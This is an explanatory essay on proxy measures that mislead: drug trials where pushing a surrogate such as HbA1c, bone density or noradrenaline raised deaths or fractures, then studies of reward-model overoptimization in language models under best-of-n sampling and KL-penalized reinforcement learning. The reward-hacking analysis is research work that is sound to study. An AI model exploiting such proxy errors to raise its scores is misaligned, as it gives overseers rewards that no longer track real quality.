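In diabetes the usual proxy is HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood glucose over two or three months. The ACCORD Study Group (2008), in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, randomized 10,251 people at high risk of heart disease to an intensive target of HbA1c below 6.0% or a standard target of 7.0% to 7.9%. After a year, median HbA1c had fallen from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive arm and 7.5% in the standard arm.

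The investigators stopped intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because 257 people had died in that arm and 203 in the other (5.0% against 4.0%, hazard ratio 1.22, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.46). Pushing the proxy further did reduce non-fatal heart attacks (3.6% against 4.6%), but patients would be unlikely to accept that benefit in exchange for a higher risk of death.

ACCORD found more deaths at the lower target. It can't show that standard treatment was better than less treatment, so it establishes only that the outcome worsened with more treatment, not that it had improved first. It is also doubtful that an HbA1c of about 6.4% caused the extra deaths. *Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, published the same year, reports the ADVANCE trial of 11,140 people, in which HbA1c was 6.5% on intensive treatment and 7.3% on standard treatment.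 Deaths were no more common on intensive treatment (hazard ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.06). ACCORD lowered glucose much faster, with HbA1c in the intensive arm falling from 8.1% to 6.7% within four months. Compared with ACCORD's standard arm, the intensive arm also had about three times as many episodes of low blood sugar that needed medical help, and people in it were twice as likely to gain more than 10 kg. No one has established which of these differences, if any, explains the deaths.

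As in the haemoglobin trials, the levels patients achieved were a misleading guide to how intensively to treat them. *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle et al., 2010) found that ACCORD patients with lower average HbA1c were less likely to die. The extra deaths on intensive treatment occurred mainly among people whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite it. A doctor who looked only at achieved levels would have concluded that lower was better, and would have intensified treatment for the patients it seemed to be harming.

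### Sodium fluoride and bone density

Older women with osteoporosis have low-density bones that break easily, and fluoride stimulates the cells that build bone. *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis* (Riggs et al., 1990) reports a four-year trial in which 202 women took calcium plus either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo.

In the women given fluoride, bone density, the proxy, rose by 35% in the lower spine and by 12% at the neck of the thigh bone compared with placebo. But they had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 on placebo.

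Bone that grows under high doses of fluoride has an abnormal structure, so it can be denser without being stronger. Density also fell by 4% in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone. A scan of the spine alone would not have shown this loss.

Riggs and colleagues tested only one dose, but comparisons across trials suggest a reversal at higher doses. *Effects of Treatment with Fluoride on Bone Mineral Density and Fracture Risk* (Vestergaard et al., 2008) pooled trials of different doses. Women taking up to about 44 mg of sodium fluoride a day had fewer fractures than controls, in the spine and elsewhere, but women taking higher doses did not. The trials differed in more than dose, though, and none randomized enough women between low and high doses to settle whether dose explains the difference.

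### Moxonidine and noradrenaline

People with severe heart failure have high levels of noradrenaline, a chemical the nervous system releases to make the heart work harder, and those with the highest levels die soonest. Beta-blockers, which block noradrenaline's effects on the heart, prolong life. Moxonidine acts on the brain to reduce the release of noradrenaline, so it looked like another way to get the same benefit.

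*Effects of Sustained-Release Moxonidine on Plasma Norepinephrine in Patients with Chronic Heart Failure* (Swedberg et al., 2002) reports the MOXSE trial, which randomized 268 patients to placebo or one of five doses, from 0.3 to 1.5 mg twice a day. After 12 weeks, noradrenaline had fallen further at higher doses, and at the highest it was about half the placebo level. Testing several doses could reveal a turning point, but the trial was far too small and short to measure an effect on deaths, so its dose-response curve covers only the proxy, noradrenaline.

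MOXCON then used the highest of these doses as its target. Cohn and colleagues (2003) reported the result in *Adverse Mortality Effect of Central Sympathetic Inhibition with Sustained-Release Moxonidine*. They had planned to enroll about 4,500 patients but stopped after 1,934. Noradrenaline fell by 19% on moxonidine and rose by 7% on placebo. However, 54 patients (5.5%) died on moxonidine, compared with 32 (3.4%) on placebo.

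Together, the two trials give only two points on the curve for the true outcome, placebo and the top dose. A weak heart may depend on some noradrenaline to keep pumping. If so, the point where benefit turns to harm lies at some moderate reduction in noradrenaline, but MOXCON had no arm that could detect it. Choosing the dose by the size of its effect on the proxy made this gap more serious, because it moved every treated patient towards the doses where any such harm would be greatest.

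### Verubecestat at two doses

Verubecestat blocks BACE-1, an enzyme that the brain needs to make amyloid-beta, the protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Egan and colleagues tested two doses against placebo in two trials, so each trial measured the clinical outcome at three dose levels, counting placebo as zero. *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Mild-to-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease* (2018) reported on 1,958 patients. *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Prodromal Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) reported on 1,454 people with memory problems but not yet dementia. In the first trial, the drug lowered amyloid-beta in the fluid around the brain by 63% to 81%.

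| Outcome (higher is worse) | Placebo | 12 mg | 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild-to-moderate disease: decline on a cognitive test over 78 weeks | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Before dementia: worsening on a clinical rating over 104 weeks | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Before dementia: progression to dementia per 100 patient-years | 19.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

In mild-to-moderate disease, the true outcome stayed flat at zero gain, as far as the trial could measure, so the shortfall equals the entire promised gain. This resembles a plateau without an earlier rise. In the earlier stage of the disease, patients on 40 mg did worse than those on placebo on the clinical rating (P = 0.01), while the difference at 12 mg was well within chance. Progression to dementia appeared worse at both doses. If these differences are real, they fit a turning point of zero.

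These results are also consistent with a turning point below 12 mg. Even 12 mg removed most of the amyloid-beta, so the trials tested only large reductions. A dose that lowered amyloid-beta by 20% or 30% might have had different effects.

### Failure on the pathway and harm outside it

Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, name two ways a perfectly measured surrogate can still mislead. The surrogate may play no causal role in the true outcome, or the drug may have other effects that are independent of the disease process. Fluoride is close to a pure case of failure on the surrogate's own pathway, because it made bone denser but no stronger. Statins are a clear case of harm outside the surrogate's pathway.

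Very high statin doses can cause rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. In the five trials of intensive treatment, Baigent and colleagues counted 14 cases on the intensive regimens and 6 on the standard ones. The whole excess came from the two trials that compared 80 mg of simvastatin with 20 mg, which had 10 cases on the higher dose and none on the lower. The other three trials, which used high doses of atorvastatin, lowered LDL more and had no excess. If low LDL itself damaged muscle, the atorvastatin trials should have had the most cases.

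Statins as a class raise the risk of diabetes. *Effects of statin therapy on diagnoses of new-onset diabetes and worsening glycaemia* (Reith, Preiss and colleagues, 2024) reported 10% more new diagnoses on low or moderate doses than on placebo, and 36% more on high doses. Average blood glucose rose only slightly, and most of the new diagnoses were in people already close to the diagnostic threshold. The 22% figure already includes any resulting damage to the heart and arteries during the trials. It does not include the other consequences of diabetes, which LDL measurements would not detect either.

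A simple model shows why such harms tend to produce a turning point. Suppose each doubling of the dose adds the same benefit $B$ through the proxy, roughly as with statins, while harm outside the pathway grows in proportion to the dose $d$:

$$T(d)=B\log_2 d-c\,d,\qquad d\ge 1.$$

Here $d$ is a multiple of some starting dose, and $T$ leaves out the benefit of that starting dose. Going from $d$ to $2d$ adds $B$ and subtracts $cd$, so it raises $T$ only while $d$ is below $B/c$. With $B=6$ and $c=0.5$, the step from 1 to 2 adds 6 and subtracts 0.5. The step from 8 to 16 still adds 6 but subtracts 4, and the step from 16 to 32 subtracts 8. The true outcome peaks at a dose of about 17, even though each unit of improvement in the proxy still brings the same benefit. A company could not find this peak by studying only the link between proxy and outcome, because the peak depends on $c$, which has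 nothing to do with the proxy.

If the harm comes from outside the pathway, a drug with fewer other effects could safely push the proxy further, as atorvastatin did. If the pathway itself fails, no drug will help, and the right response is a different proxy or a less ambitious target. The best way to tell which is happening is to compare drugs that move the same marker by the same amount. By that test, ADVANCE suggests that the deaths in ACCORD had more to do with how glucose was lowered than with the level it reached.

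The haemoglobin trials don't show whether the harm arose on the pathway or outside it. Thicker blood clots more readily, and harm from that would be a failure on the pathway. But patients in the higher-target arm of CHOIR also needed almost twice as much epoetin (11,215 units a week against 6,276), and the drug may promote clotting or raise blood pressure directly. Patients in the higher-target arm of the Normal Hematocrit Trial also received intravenous iron more often, and dialysis cleaned their blood less well. Randomizing the target changed all of these at once. The verubecestat result is ambiguous too, because BACE-1, the enzyme it blocks, also cuts other proteins that nerve cells use. CAST is a likely case of harm outside the pathway, because its drugs could themselves trigger fatal arrhythmias.

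### Cancer drugs and the highest tolerated dose

For most of the history of chemotherapy, developers gave cancer patients the highest dose they could bear. In the standard first trial, three patients take a low dose. If none has a severe side effect during the first treatment cycle, usually three or four weeks, three more take a higher dose, and so on. The increases stop when at least two patients out of three to six have severe side effects, and the next lower dose becomes the maximum tolerated dose. Later trials often tested only this dose.

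The reasoning suited the drugs of the time. Classic chemotherapy kills dividing cells, both in the tumour and in the bone marrow and gut, and in laboratory animals a somewhat larger dose could kill many more cancer cells. Side effects were therefore evidence that the drug was working. This in effect made toxicity a second proxy, and developers raised doses as far as patients could tolerate.

Many newer drugs block one particular protein, and their benefit levels off once they have blocked nearly all of it. Patients may take these drugs for months or years, so constant mild diarrhoea or fatigue can matter more than a rare severe reaction. A trial that covers only the first few weeks hardly captures these milder effects. Patients who can't tolerate a dose skip it or stop taking the drug, and lose whatever benefit it had.

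In its 2024 guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products for the Treatment of Oncologic Diseases*, the FDA advises companies to find a suitable dose before they apply for approval. It recommends randomizing patients to several doses, measuring the drug in their blood, and comparing both its activity and its side effects, including mild but persistent ones and the share of patients who have to reduce or stop treatment. The trial doesn't need to be large enough to prove that one dose is better than another. This keeps it affordable, but a trial that small will usually measure tumour shrinkage well and survival badly. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate, and Kemp and Prasad report that the FDA relied on it for 31 of the 83 cancer drug uses approved between 2009 and 2014.

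Sotorasib, a lung-cancer drug that blocks a mutant form of the protein KRAS, shows what such a comparison can deliver. In its first trial the developer, Amgen, raised the dose to 960 mg a day without reaching a limit on tolerability, and carried that dose forward. When the FDA granted accelerated approval in 2021, it required Amgen to compare 960 mg with a lower dose. Hochmair and colleagues (2024) published the results for 209 patients:

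| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 104 | 105 |
| Tumour shrank substantially | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |

Side effects such as diarrhoea were somewhat more common at 960 mg. The response rate was about 8 percentage points higher at 960 mg than at 240 mg, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 20, so the higher dose could be slightly worse or a good deal better. These data are consistent with either a plateau between the two doses or a modest continuing benefit.

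The fourfold difference in dose also overstates the difference in patients' exposure to the drug. The body absorbs proportionally less sotorasib as the dose rises, and according to the drug's label, blood levels are similar across doses from 180 to 960 mg. If patients in the two arms had nearly the same amount of drug in their blood, we should expect similar results, and the comparison tells us little about the effect of changing that amount. This hardly weakens the case for giving patients the smaller dose. The FDA nevertheless accepted in December 2023 that Amgen had met the requirement, and the approved dose stayed at 960 mg.

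## Gold and proxy reward under best-of-n sampling

Few drug trials test more than two or three doses, because each extra dose needs more patients. Researchers who use best-of-n sampling can test hundreds of values of n in one experiment, if they have a judge that is cheaper than human raters.

### A gold model instead of human judges

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model because human judges would have cost too much. Estimating how often people prefer one answer to another takes many labels, especially when the answers are close in quality. OpenAI had earlier trained the 6-billion-parameter gold model on human preferences as part of its work on InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

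The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers that people had written. It produced pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. The higher-scoring answer was always labeled as preferred, so these labels were more consistent than human ones. The researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They left out two smaller proxies that did little better than guessing. They then used each proxy to select answers and recorded the gold scores of those answers.

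Their paper shows the winners for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| Answers drawn (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
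| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, while the gold score goes up, down and up again. Only the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. The last row also shows an error in the gold model, which scores the pothole answer above the correct one.

### One large sample for every smaller n

The researchers drew one large sample of N answers per prompt and used it to estimate the result for every smaller n, because drawing a fresh set for each n would waste most of the computation. They took the method from a 2021 paper by Nakano and colleagues on WebGPT, a question-answering system.

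The idea is to average over every possible subset of n answers. Sort the N answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let $g_{(i)}$ be the gold score of the answer in position $i$. This answer wins a subset if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat R_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_{(i)}.$$

Five answers with n = 2 give ten possible pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score is selected in four of them, the second in three, the third in two and the fourth in one, so their gold scores get weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate, and it varies less than an estimate based on a few random subsets.

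The estimate gets less reliable as n approaches N. The top answer has a weight of n/N, so at the far right of the curve, where n equals N, each prompt contributes a single answer. Neighbouring points also reuse the same answers, so the curve can look smooth there even if it is quite uncertain.

### The fitted curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues tried various formulas and settled on one for the average gain in gold reward under best-of-n:

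$$R=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here KL is the best-of-n value, log n − (n − 1)/n, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each proxy. The term $ad$ makes gold reward rise in proportion to $d$. The term $bd^2$ is negligible at first but eventually outweighs $ad$.

To find the peak, set the derivative of $R$ to zero. This gives $a-2bd=0$, so

$$d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=\frac{a^2}{4b^2},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

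The whole gain is gone at $d=a/b$, which is twice as far along in $d$ and therefore four times as far in KL.

Suppose $a=1$ and $b=0.25$. The peak is then at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
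| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Sampling 16 candidates already achieves 90% of the best possible gain, and by n = 1,000 the gain has fallen by only 5%. A researcher who stopped there could easily mistake this reversal for a plateau.

The peak is hard to locate, but missing it reduces the gain only slightly. The best n would be about 1,400 if $b$ were 0.2 and about 43 if $b$ were 0.3. If $b$ were actually 0.25, a developer who used either value of n would still get at least 94% of the maximum gain.

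### From 1,000 candidates to 60,000

The researchers chose this formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats, and the curve they had fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit from a formula chosen afterwards, which they could have adjusted to match the new data.

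The test is less demanding than it may seem from the sixtyfold increase in n, because the formula uses $d$, which rose by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The formula could still fail at larger n.

Proxy scores were harder to predict than gold scores, even though best-of-n sampling optimized the proxy directly. Proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and predictions based on low-KL data were too low at high KL.

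### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

With the policy and the amount of training data held fixed, both constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. The constant $b$ fell, so with larger proxies the gold reward began to fall only after more selection. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

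More training data also helped, though $a$ and $b$ followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for more steps on the same comparisons made almost no difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655.

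Gao and colleagues suspected that any two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether the loss came from a larger model or more data, but they found only weak evidence for this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained one kind of judge to reason before choosing the better of two stories and another to choose immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The policies were optimized by training rather than best-of-n sampling, and the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the result does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

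A larger policy did not make the reversal worse. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They had expected the larger policy to peak at a lower KL, though two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

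### Do the two constants measure different mechanisms?

Gao and colleagues link $a$ to regressional Goodhart and $b$ to extremal Goodhart. They interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and $a$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and the lower $b$ of larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness.

The normal model of selection supports the reading of $a$. It predicts a gain of $\rho m_n$ standard deviations, where $\rho$ is the proxy's predictive validity and $m_n$ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. This maximum is almost proportional to $d$, rising only from $1.30d$ at n = 10 to $1.34d$ at n = 10,000. The model therefore predicts a nearly straight line, with $a$ about $1.3\rho$ and $b$ close to zero.

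A clearly positive $b$ shows that the normal model is wrong, but not why. Rare artifacts, heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on the true reward can all bend the curve downwards. Researchers would have to examine the winning answers to tell these causes apart.

### Does gold reward always have a single peak?

The fitted formula has exactly one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that would give a more general rule: under best-of-n, the average of any bounded, non-negative true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or turns exactly once. The turn could be a peak, or a low point after which the reward recovers.

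The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose we rank a policy's answers by proxy score. The bottom half are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are bad, and the top 0.1% are good. The probability that best-of-n picks a good answer is

$$0.9^n-0.5^n+1-0.999^n.$$

The value is 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45, 63% at n = 1,000 and 99% at n = 5,000, and the curve changes direction twice.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a safer version of this claim. If the average true reward of the answers at each proxy rank rises up to some rank and then falls, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak, and once an extra candidate stops helping, no further candidate will help. The condition can fail when researchers average over different prompts. If easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late, the combined curve can have several turning points even though each prompt has only one. So the smooth curve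 that Gao and colleagues found is a regularity in their data, and a developer with a different mix of prompts may see another shape.

### How peak reward grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues left open how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the gain and tested its shape with newer models.

The limit comes from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of all possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only a fraction $p$ of the responses are relevant to a given prompt. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The data provide no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only an average reward. At best, the policy picks the top response among the roughly $2pM$ relevant ones in the data. The average maximum of $m$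 normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, so the expected gain is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

The KL budget $K$, meaning how far the policy may move from the reference policy, puts a separate ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on it. The lower of the two applies:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, for example, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 6.4 nats brings no further gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the maximum gain rises to 4.2 standard deviations and the useful KL budget to 8.7 nats.

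Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let the KL budget grow with log M. Slower growth wastes data, and faster growth risks overoptimization. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons can justify sampling about ten times as many candidates.

That rate may be too generous. To show that a policy can get close to the ceiling, the researchers have to specify which comparisons to collect. Their scheme compares every pair in a small group of responses, so 300,000 comparisons cover only 774 responses. The guaranteed gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of up to about 1.4, and the number of candidates needed to reach it grows only with the square root of $M$.

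The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with every proxy for values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The researchers compared that formula with three others, each with a free intercept and slope. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit. In the table, "tilting" means reweighting all 8,192 answers by their proxy scores instead of picking the top one, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

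| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With exact labels, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, the difference was never statistically significant, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels.

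The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. Once each has its own intercept and slope, they differ by only about 4% of the total rise. Both also predict similar, diminishing returns from more preference data. A further tenfold increase, to 3 million comparisons, would add 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 under one formula and 37% under the other.

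To imitate human disagreement, the researchers made noisy labels by drawing each one at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, instead of always favouring the answer with the higher gold score. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The theory predicts the same pattern with noise, but only with more data, which may explain the looser fits. The theory also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but the real scores were skewed towards low values on the four prompts that the researchers examined.

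The experiment has two limitations that matter for the advice. The advice about KL budgets concerns the position of the peak, but the researchers fitted formulas only for its height. They also added data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer collected more comparisons on the same prompts.

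### How well gold models stand in for people

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues, who leave human preferences to future work, asked people to judge the optimized answers. A gold model can share the proxy's mistakes, especially if both come from the same model family, as they did in the 2022 experiment. Gao and colleagues warn that such correlations may limit how well their results apply to real settings. If both models overrate the same bad answers, the gold reward will keep rising after people stop seeing improvement.

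Testing the gold model against human labels in advance helps only partly. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge with 32 billion parameters, which agreed with 79% of preferences inferred from Reddit votes on human-written stories. Finding a turning point depends on judging stories written by an optimized policy, and they point out that the 79% figure doesn't show how well the judge would agree with people about those.

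*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) predicts gains in human ratings after small moves away from the reference policy. The paper checks its predictions only up to a distance of 0.10 on its scale, but the median distance for best-of-2 was already between 0.166 and 0.193, depending on the dataset. Of 2,101 best-of-n results with n from 2 to 64, only four fell within the checked range.

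Problems with checkable answers don't need a gold model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n on such problems as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. It shows that a reversal can occur even when both groups have normally distributed scores, if the scores of incorrect answers vary more.

For instance, suppose half of all answers are correct. Scores for correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while scores for incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 0.5, 63% are correct. That share falls to 50% above 2 and 6% above 4, so most of the highest-scoring answers are incorrect even though correct answers score higher on average. These experiments confirm that reversals also happen when the true outcome is known with certainty, though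 whether an answer is correct is a much narrower question than whether people would endorse it.

### Softened best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n always picks the top scorer, however small its lead. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) describes a method that also draws n candidates but picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the candidate's proxy reward and $\lambda$ is a setting called the temperature. With three candidates scoring 1, 2 and 3, a temperature of 1 gives the top scorer a 67% chance of being picked. At 0.2 its chance is over 99%, and at 10 the choice is almost even.

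At a fixed temperature $\lambda$, drawing more candidates brings the method closer to the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\lambda))/n$. With 1,000 candidates, this bound is 0.04 nats at a temperature of 0.2 but 5.5 nats at 0.1, so lower temperatures can need far more candidates.

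Softening also limits how far extra candidates can move the policy from the reference policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound which implies that if proxy rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, this distance never exceeds $R_{\max}/\lambda$ nats, where $\lambda$ is the temperature. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.2, the limit is 5 nats. Ordinary best-of-n passes 5 nats at about n = 400, and the distance keeps growing with n.

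They also derive upper limits on how much true reward each method can lose compared with the best possible policy. For ordinary best-of-n, the limit depends on the proxy's single largest error. For the softened version, it depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, plus a term for not fully maximizing the proxy. Softening should therefore help most when a few errors are much worse than the rest. However, a smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller.

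Aminian and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4o judging harmlessness. With a weak reward model, the answers became more harmful at large n, and softening made this increase in harm smaller. The test covered only one small policy and one kind of quality. The judge's instructions were also inconsistent, defining scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then asking for 1, 2 or 3.

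Khalaf and colleagues used a gold-model design closer to the 2022 experiment. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on a larger reward model's preferences and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In cases where gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, softened best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak gold reward without the later fall. Stopping ordinary best-of-n at the right n could also avoid the fall.

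Both remedies depend on finding the right setting, and Khalaf and colleagues needed gold scores to find it. Their tuning method uses a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores to calculate where further optimization against the proxy stops helping. If the proxy is misleading from the start, the best choice is an infinite temperature, at which the proxy has no effect and the answer is an ordinary sample from the reference policy.

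## Gold and proxy reward under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can push the proxy much further than best-of-n sampling, and the KL penalty is a common way to restrain it.

### The objective and its coefficient

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* applies the penalty to one response at a time, replacing the reward $r(y)$ with $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses $2.3\beta$. The average of these deductions over the policy's responses is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

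The coefficient therefore sets the minimum proxy reward that each additional nat of KL divergence must add to be worthwhile. At $\beta=0.1$, that minimum is 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a coefficient of 0.01 may be much stricter in one experiment than in another.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

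We can apply the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, to the three-response example from the opening section, in which the rare worst response has the highest proxy reward:

| Coefficient β | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
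| 0.035 | 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

The turning point is near $\beta=0.035$. A stricter penalty gives up some of the available gain, and a looser one lets the worst response take over. (Real training only approximates these ideal policies.)

The penalty works here because the overrated response is rare under the reference policy, so making it much more likely incurs a large KL penalty. It doesn't offer this protection when the proxy ranks two common responses in the wrong order. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, shows that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on their proxy rewards for a given $\beta$. If the worse output scores higher by 1, it becomes 7.4 times as likely as the better one at $\beta=0.5$ and 22,000 times as likely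 at $\beta=0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a small exact model of this problem, in which the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common. Even a restricted form of optimization cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, while the proxy reward reached 0.87.

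### The fitted curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues trained policies against the same kind of proxy models that they had used for best-of-n. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and mostly left out the KL penalty. The formula that best fitted the gain in gold reward was

$$R=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero. This gives $a-b\log d-b=0$, so

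$$\log d^*=\frac{a}{b}-1,\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=e^{2(a/b-1)},\qquad R^*=b\,d^*.$$

The gain falls back to zero when $\log d=a/b$. At that point, $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, so the KL is about 7.4 times its value there, compared with four times for the best-of-n formula.

With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is at $\log d=1$, so $d$ is about 2.72 and the KL divergence is about 7.4 nats:

| KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
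|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 0.82 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

As with best-of-n, the top of the curve is flat. Stopping at either 4 or 16 nats gives at least 90% of the maximum gain.

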